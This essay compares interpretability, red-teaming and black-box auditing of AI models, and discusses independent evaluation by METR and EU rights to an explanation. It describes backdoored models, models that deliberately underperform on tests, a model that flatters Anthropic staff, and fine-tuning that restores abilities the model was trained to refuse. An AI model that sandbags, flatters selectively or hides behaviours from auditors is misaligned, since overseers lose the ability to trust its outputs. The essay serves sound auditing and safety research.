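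In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what made them fire and what they added to the output, then used those neurons to detect harmful text and steer models. For detection, the neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they did about as well as methods that need training. The best choice for detection may therefore depend on whether labelled examples are available. A company watching for a familiar kind of misuse can collect them and train a classifier, while an auditor looking for something new may have none.

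Shone and Dunlap also compared the neurons in altered models, including some with backdoors, to the same neurons in the original versions. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. An auditor needs both versions, which developers usually have but outsiders often lack.

### Why the results differ

The clearest evidence comes from AuditBench, which varied how the target model was trained while keeping the behaviours, the original model and the agent the same. Depending on the training, the average effect of white-box tools ranged from a gain of almost seven points to a loss of nearly four. Testing only the easiest class of model would have made these tools look much more useful than they were on the others.

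Planting a behaviour may also make it unusually visible. Karvonen and colleagues describe models trained to keep a secret word. A good way to find the word was to look at the concepts active just before the model replied and pick one that appeared nowhere in the conversation. This couldn't work for Gemma's mistake about the range, because "max" and "min" were already in the prompt. This difference in visibility probably explains part of the gap between CHIVE and the auditing games, but the tasks also differ, which may explain some of the rest. An auditor in a game has to come up with the answer, while the agent in CHIVE only judges a proposed cause. A cleaner comparison would put CHIVE's yes-or-no questions to agents studying planted behaviours.

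A more skilful agent would probably have done better on AuditBench. Haiku 4.5 missed good clues and neglected useful tools, and some techniques that had given no benefit became the best in the study once a helper was added. Stronger agents might also get more from white-box tools. But CHIVE used much more capable models and still found no uplift, so lack of skill can't be the whole explanation. A stronger agent also does better without a tool, so there is less for the tool to improve.

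Whether a tool reads activations or changes them is a less reliable guide to how well it works. In AuditBench, one form of steering was among the best white-box tools and another was the worst tool tested. An intervention can show that something affects a model's behaviour, but the agent still has to work out whether a fault in the altered model is real or was caused by the intervention.

None of these comparisons fully tests the strongest argument for looking inside a model: it might have a hidden behaviour that ordinary tests never trigger. CHIVE only investigates behaviours that appear in at least 30% of responses to a prompt. A rule like the lender's, which applies only to an income of 41,337, would almost certainly never appear in its data. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests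 of their abilities.

AuditBench includes some behaviours with narrow triggers, and the results don't always favour white-box tools. One set of models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, and none of the white-box tools helped. When the agent used a helper to make the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then posed as people from different companies, asked the same questions as each, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

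## What each kind of tool can establish, and for whom

There is a good case for distinguishing attacks, audits and interpretations, because they support different conclusions, need different access to the model and serve different people. An auditing game scores every tool by whether the auditor identifies the planted behaviour. That score makes the tools easy to rank, but it doesn't measure how much a finding proves or who can rely on it.

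### How far a result reaches

Suppose an auditor samples 300 applicants from district D, all with an income of 80 and no missed payments. Under the lender's formula each scores 4.0 − 1.2 = 2.8, above the threshold of 1, so the lender approves them all. Applicants from elsewhere with the same record score 4.0 and are also approved. The auditor finds no gap in approval rates, but the formula still subtracts 1.2 for district D. If someone from district D with an income of 40 and no missed payments applies next year, the lender will refuse them because they score 0.8, although they would score 2.0 and be approved anywhere else.

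Such a lopsided sample could easily arise. If the lender had refused many poorer residents of district D in the past, their neighbours might have stopped applying, leaving only applicants the rule doesn't affect. If the 300 are a random sample of this year's applicants from D, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the lender refuses fewer than 1% of that group. That claim is correct, and a bigger sample would make it more precise, but it would still cover only the people who applied this year.

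An attacker who starts from one of these applications will also find nothing. An attacker who starts from an income of 40 will succeed, which proves that an address can decide a loan but doesn't show whether it decides one application in ten or one in a million. Someone who reads the formula can work out that, for people with no missed payments, the district decides the loan at every income above 20 and up to 44, even if no one with such an income has ever applied.

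| Result | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An attack succeeds | The model fails on this input | How often it fails |
| An attack fails | This search found nothing | Whether a better search would |
| An audit finds equal approval rates | The rates are similar among people like those in the sample | What happens to everyone else |
| An interpretation finds the −1.2 | Which applicants the district affects, tested or not | How many of them will apply, and whether the term is justified |

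Casper and colleagues warn in their paper on audit access that a developer who knows the tests can also change the model's answers on the tested cases without fixing the flaw. A lender that knew which applications the auditor would submit could do this easily.

A failed attack can be stronger evidence than the table suggests if the attacker used a powerful method. For example, finding no failures with gradients is better evidence than finding none by hand. Some attackers change a network's activations directly, which can expose failures that are hard to trigger through the input. Casper and colleagues report that image models which withstand these attacks also tend to withstand attacks on their inputs.

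Comparing approval rates has advantages too. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that black-box methods don't depend on how a system works. If the lender replaced its formula with a neural network, the auditor could repeat the same comparison, while the person who had read the −1.2 would have to start again. The comparison is only informative, though, if the lender gives the auditor the model it uses for customers.

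### When the mechanism is a hypothesis

The −1.2 is written in the formula, so nobody has to infer it, but a claim about a network's mechanism is a hypothesis. Suppose researchers find a pattern of activations that appears for applicants from district D, and deleting the pattern turns many refusals into approvals. They might conclude that the network marks applicants down for living in D. But the pattern could stand for low house prices, which are common in D but also occur elsewhere. To check, the researchers would have to test applicants from other cheap districts and from the expensive streets in D. Deleting the pattern could also have disturbed something unrelated.

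Their evidence then comes from a finite set of test cases, as the auditor's does, but they gain a claim that applies beyond those cases and that a single new case could contradict. An approval rate doesn't predict the outcome for an applicant unlike those in the sample, so that outcome can't prove it wrong. Today's tools may not provide this advantage, since the ones that Karvonen and colleagues tested with CHIVE did not help an agent predict what untried edits would do.

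Showing that a mechanism exists is also much easier than showing that none does. Anyone reading the lender's formula can see that it has three terms and that only one includes the district. In a network, researchers might correctly identify one component that penalises district D but miss another that does so only at low incomes. Like a successful attack, finding the first component proves that the problem exists, but not that there is nothing else to find.

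Casper and colleagues suggest a way to get evidence that a model lacks a behavior. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect answers and look for pandering. With access to the activations, the auditor can train a small program, called a probe, to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no probe could do this, the chatbot would have no information on which to base its pandering. But an auditor can only show that the probes they trained failed, and a more complicated one might succeed. Even if a probe succeeds, the chatbot may not use the information.

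The tools still differ when applied to networks, though less than they do for the lender's formula, and their differences make them more useful together. Someone who suspects a district effect after examining a network's activations can choose applications for an attack to test it. If the attack succeeds, an auditor can count how many real applicants are in the affected range. Each person here depends on what the others found, and three attacks would not do the same job, although Casper called interpretability tools "entirely fungible" with other techniques.

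### What access permits

A year after making that argument, Casper co-led the paper on audit access, which sets out in detail what auditors cannot do without the right kind of access. In simplified form:

| Technique | Least access it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Test sets, attacks by hand, attacks developed on another model | Queries |
| Attacks guided by the probability of each output | Output probabilities |
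| Gradient-based attacks, attacks on activations, mechanistic interpretability, further training | The ability to run programs on the weights |
| Checks of the training data, code and development methods | Information from the developer |

Attacks appear in three of the four rows, so access separates attacks from interpretations less neatly than you would expect from the argument for three kinds of tool. But access does limit which tools a person can substitute for one another. An engineer at the lender can choose between reading the weights, attacking the model and checking the records, while a journalist who can only submit applications doesn't have that choice. Orgad and colleagues see a tension here, because people often justify interpretability by the dangers of the most powerful models, yet most methods need weights and activations that the owners of those models keep private.

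Further training deserves more attention in this debate as a method distinct from input attacks and interpretation. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but the underlying ability often remains, and training on a small number of harmful examples can make the model use it again. An auditor who can train the model may therefore find that it can still do what it refuses to do for an auditor who can only query it.

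Even someone with full access to the weights can't tell from the lender's formula how the −1.2 got there, or whether an engineer warned about it and a manager ignored the warning. Those facts are in records and people's memories.

Companies restrict access for reasons such as protecting trade secrets and preventing model theft. Casper and colleagues think that auditors can work around many of these concerns. A developer could let auditors run programs on the weights remotely without letting them copy the weights, although this is hard to secure because an auditor could reconstruct the model from some combinations of weights and activations. Auditors could also work on the developer's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Financial auditors already handle confidential information routinely under contract.

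In January 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading private models had only black-box access and limited documentation. Some now have far more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

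This kind of access doesn't correspond to any single row of the table. Employees can read internal documents and ask colleagues what happened, which no interface to the weights would allow. They can also run their own experiments on a model's activations if they get the necessary tools and computing power. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face stresses that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. If models' written reasoning becomes less informative, as Anthropic expects, evaluators will have a greater need for white-box access.

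### Who examined the model

When an assessment relies on deep access, outside readers may not be able to see the evidence behind its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

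Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. Outsiders cannot fully check either judgement, so it matters who METR is and what it was free to write.

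It would matter much less to an engineer at Anthropic, who could look at the evidence directly. The difference is clearest in METR's earlier review of what Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded about misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that the developers did not intend. The company based its case on eight main claims. One was that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Tests of the models supply some of the evidence, but someone still has to judge whether the claims follow from it. One section contains Claude's review of the assessment. Claude may well have caught mistakes, but it belongs to the family of models whose safety was being assessed.

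Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had read the internal version, and examples missing from the public one led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

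If Anthropic's own staff had written the same review, word for word, the company's engineers would have learned just as much from it. But the public would have had less reason to believe the reassuring parts, because the company benefits from them, and no way to know whether the company had left out something worse.

The conditions of the review affect its value in the same way. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted any part but did neither. METR changed only some wording and part of its method after hearing the company's comments. METR disclosed all this, so readers can take it into account. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that under the October agreement the company can no longer veto METR's conclusions, although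 it can still require redactions.

An outside reader can also catch mistakes that don't involve a model's internals. Anthropic's February risk report based part of its case on a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the report and objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. It also noticed that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that no attack or autoencoder would have found. METR agreed with the report that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

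METR's independence is open to dispute. It takes no payment for its assessments, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies have let it use their models for free. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on METR's pilot with four large developers, acknowledges that the need for good relations with them affected the design of the process, METR's pushback on redactions and some of its claims. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because Anthropic could end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors. Gyges also thinks that METR, with a staff of about 35, is far too small and would fail the independence tests that apply to accountants.

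Gyges is right that the arrangement lacks legal force. In the United States, financial auditors must follow statutory rules on conflicts of interest, but no comparable rules protect METR's position at Anthropic. METR's published criticism is some evidence that it does more than lend the company credibility. But METR has so far agreed with Anthropic that the risk is low, so nobody has seen what would happen if it concluded that the company should stop.

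Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that other people can evaluate the evaluators. If a company brought in a friendly reviewer who published only a verdict, outsiders would find it hard to tell that the reviewer was friendly. Cotra also doubts that "verifying" is the right word for most of this work, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to confirm or disprove. Birhane and colleagues define an audit as a comparison of its target with stated expectations, so when those expectations are vague, an outside investigation is closer to ordinary science.

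### What a refused applicant is owed

Unlike the engineers and the public, the applicant in district D with an income of 50 and one missed payment wants to know why the lender refused their particular application. In the European Union, they may have a right to be told.

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has restricted decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A lender can still make such a decision if, for example, it is necessary for a contract or the applicant has explicitly consented. In those cases the applicant can give their view, contest the decision and demand that a person intervene. Article 15 entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions, though Article 22 does not mention an explanation.

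The EU's Court of Justice clarified what that means in February 2025, in a case where a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that people need a concise and intelligible explanation, so giving them a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that telling them how different data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

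Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a more explicit right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a significant decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including most systems for judging creditworthiness, and the person affected believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right can apply even when a loan officer makes the final decision. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. The Act as adopted in 2024 made Article 86 applicable from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so lenders may have to comply later.

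These rights don't depend on whether an explanation improves the model. The lender's engineers already have the formula and would learn nothing from a letter to the applicant. Orgad and colleagues want researchers to consider people other than engineers, such as clinicians and policymakers, but they still judge an interpretation by the decisions it leads to. The lender owes the applicant an explanation even if the applicant reads it, understands it and does nothing.

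A true explanation can also be selective. The refused applicant would have got the loan if they had missed no payments, had an income above 64 or lived at another address, but a lender worried about a discrimination claim might mention only the missed payment. The applicant would learn that paying on time matters, but nothing about the effect of the district. The court's suggestion does not settle which of these changes a lender must disclose.

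Even an honest lender may struggle to explain a complicated model's decisions correctly. Casper and colleagues warn that many black-box methods fail to identify which parts of an input caused an output, and that a dishonest company can manipulate these methods to make a harmful decision look innocent. Language models also tend to explain their own decisions in ways that don't match how they reached them. White-box methods offer more ways to produce and check an explanation, but we shouldn't expect too much from them, because most attribution methods did no better than an edge detector at locating a trojan.

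### A longer list of goals

Casper could accept all of this and add to the list of goals, including giving the public a trustworthy assessment and giving an applicant a true account of a decision. Scientists have other goals. Gambhir and colleagues hold that a genuine discovery in physics needs both interpretability and explainability. But a network that stands in for a slow simulation can be close to a black box, provided that it reproduces the simulation's results and physicists know where it stops being reliable. In each case people can still choose tools by what they want to achieve, so the advice to group tools by goal still holds.

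It still holds, but in a weaker form. The parable of Alice and Bob has a winner because it has only one goal, a classifier that works. With several goals, a tool can be best for one and useless for another, and engineering has no method for weighing an applicant's rights against a more accurate model. The complaint about grading on a curve then applies only to tools that share a goal. It would still be fair to compare Alice's method with Bob's as ways of repairing the classifier, but not to mark down an explanation meant for an applicant because it didn't repair anything.

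Some of the new goals also can't be met by substituting one kind of work for another. If the goal is for an applicant to know why the lender refused them, building a fairer model next year doesn't achieve it, and deleting the old formula could make it impossible. If the goal is for an outsider to check a company's claims, work by the company's own staff can't achieve it, however good their tools are. Including these goals restores much of the separation between interpreting, attacking and auditing that Casper wanted to remove. Definitions also matter again, because a lender with a legal duty to explain needs to know what counts as an explanation.

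The list of goals could become so long that it excludes nothing. A researcher with an attractive picture of a neuron could always say that the goal was insight. Casper's original standard avoided this by judging a tool on whether it helps people design, develop or deploy a model. A longer list needs some equivalent, such as pairing each goal with a test that a tool could fail. To test explanations given to applicants, a regulator could change the facts cited in a letter and check whether the decision changes. Researchers could also measure whether people who receive such letters get more of the lender's mistakes corrected than people who receive only a refusal.
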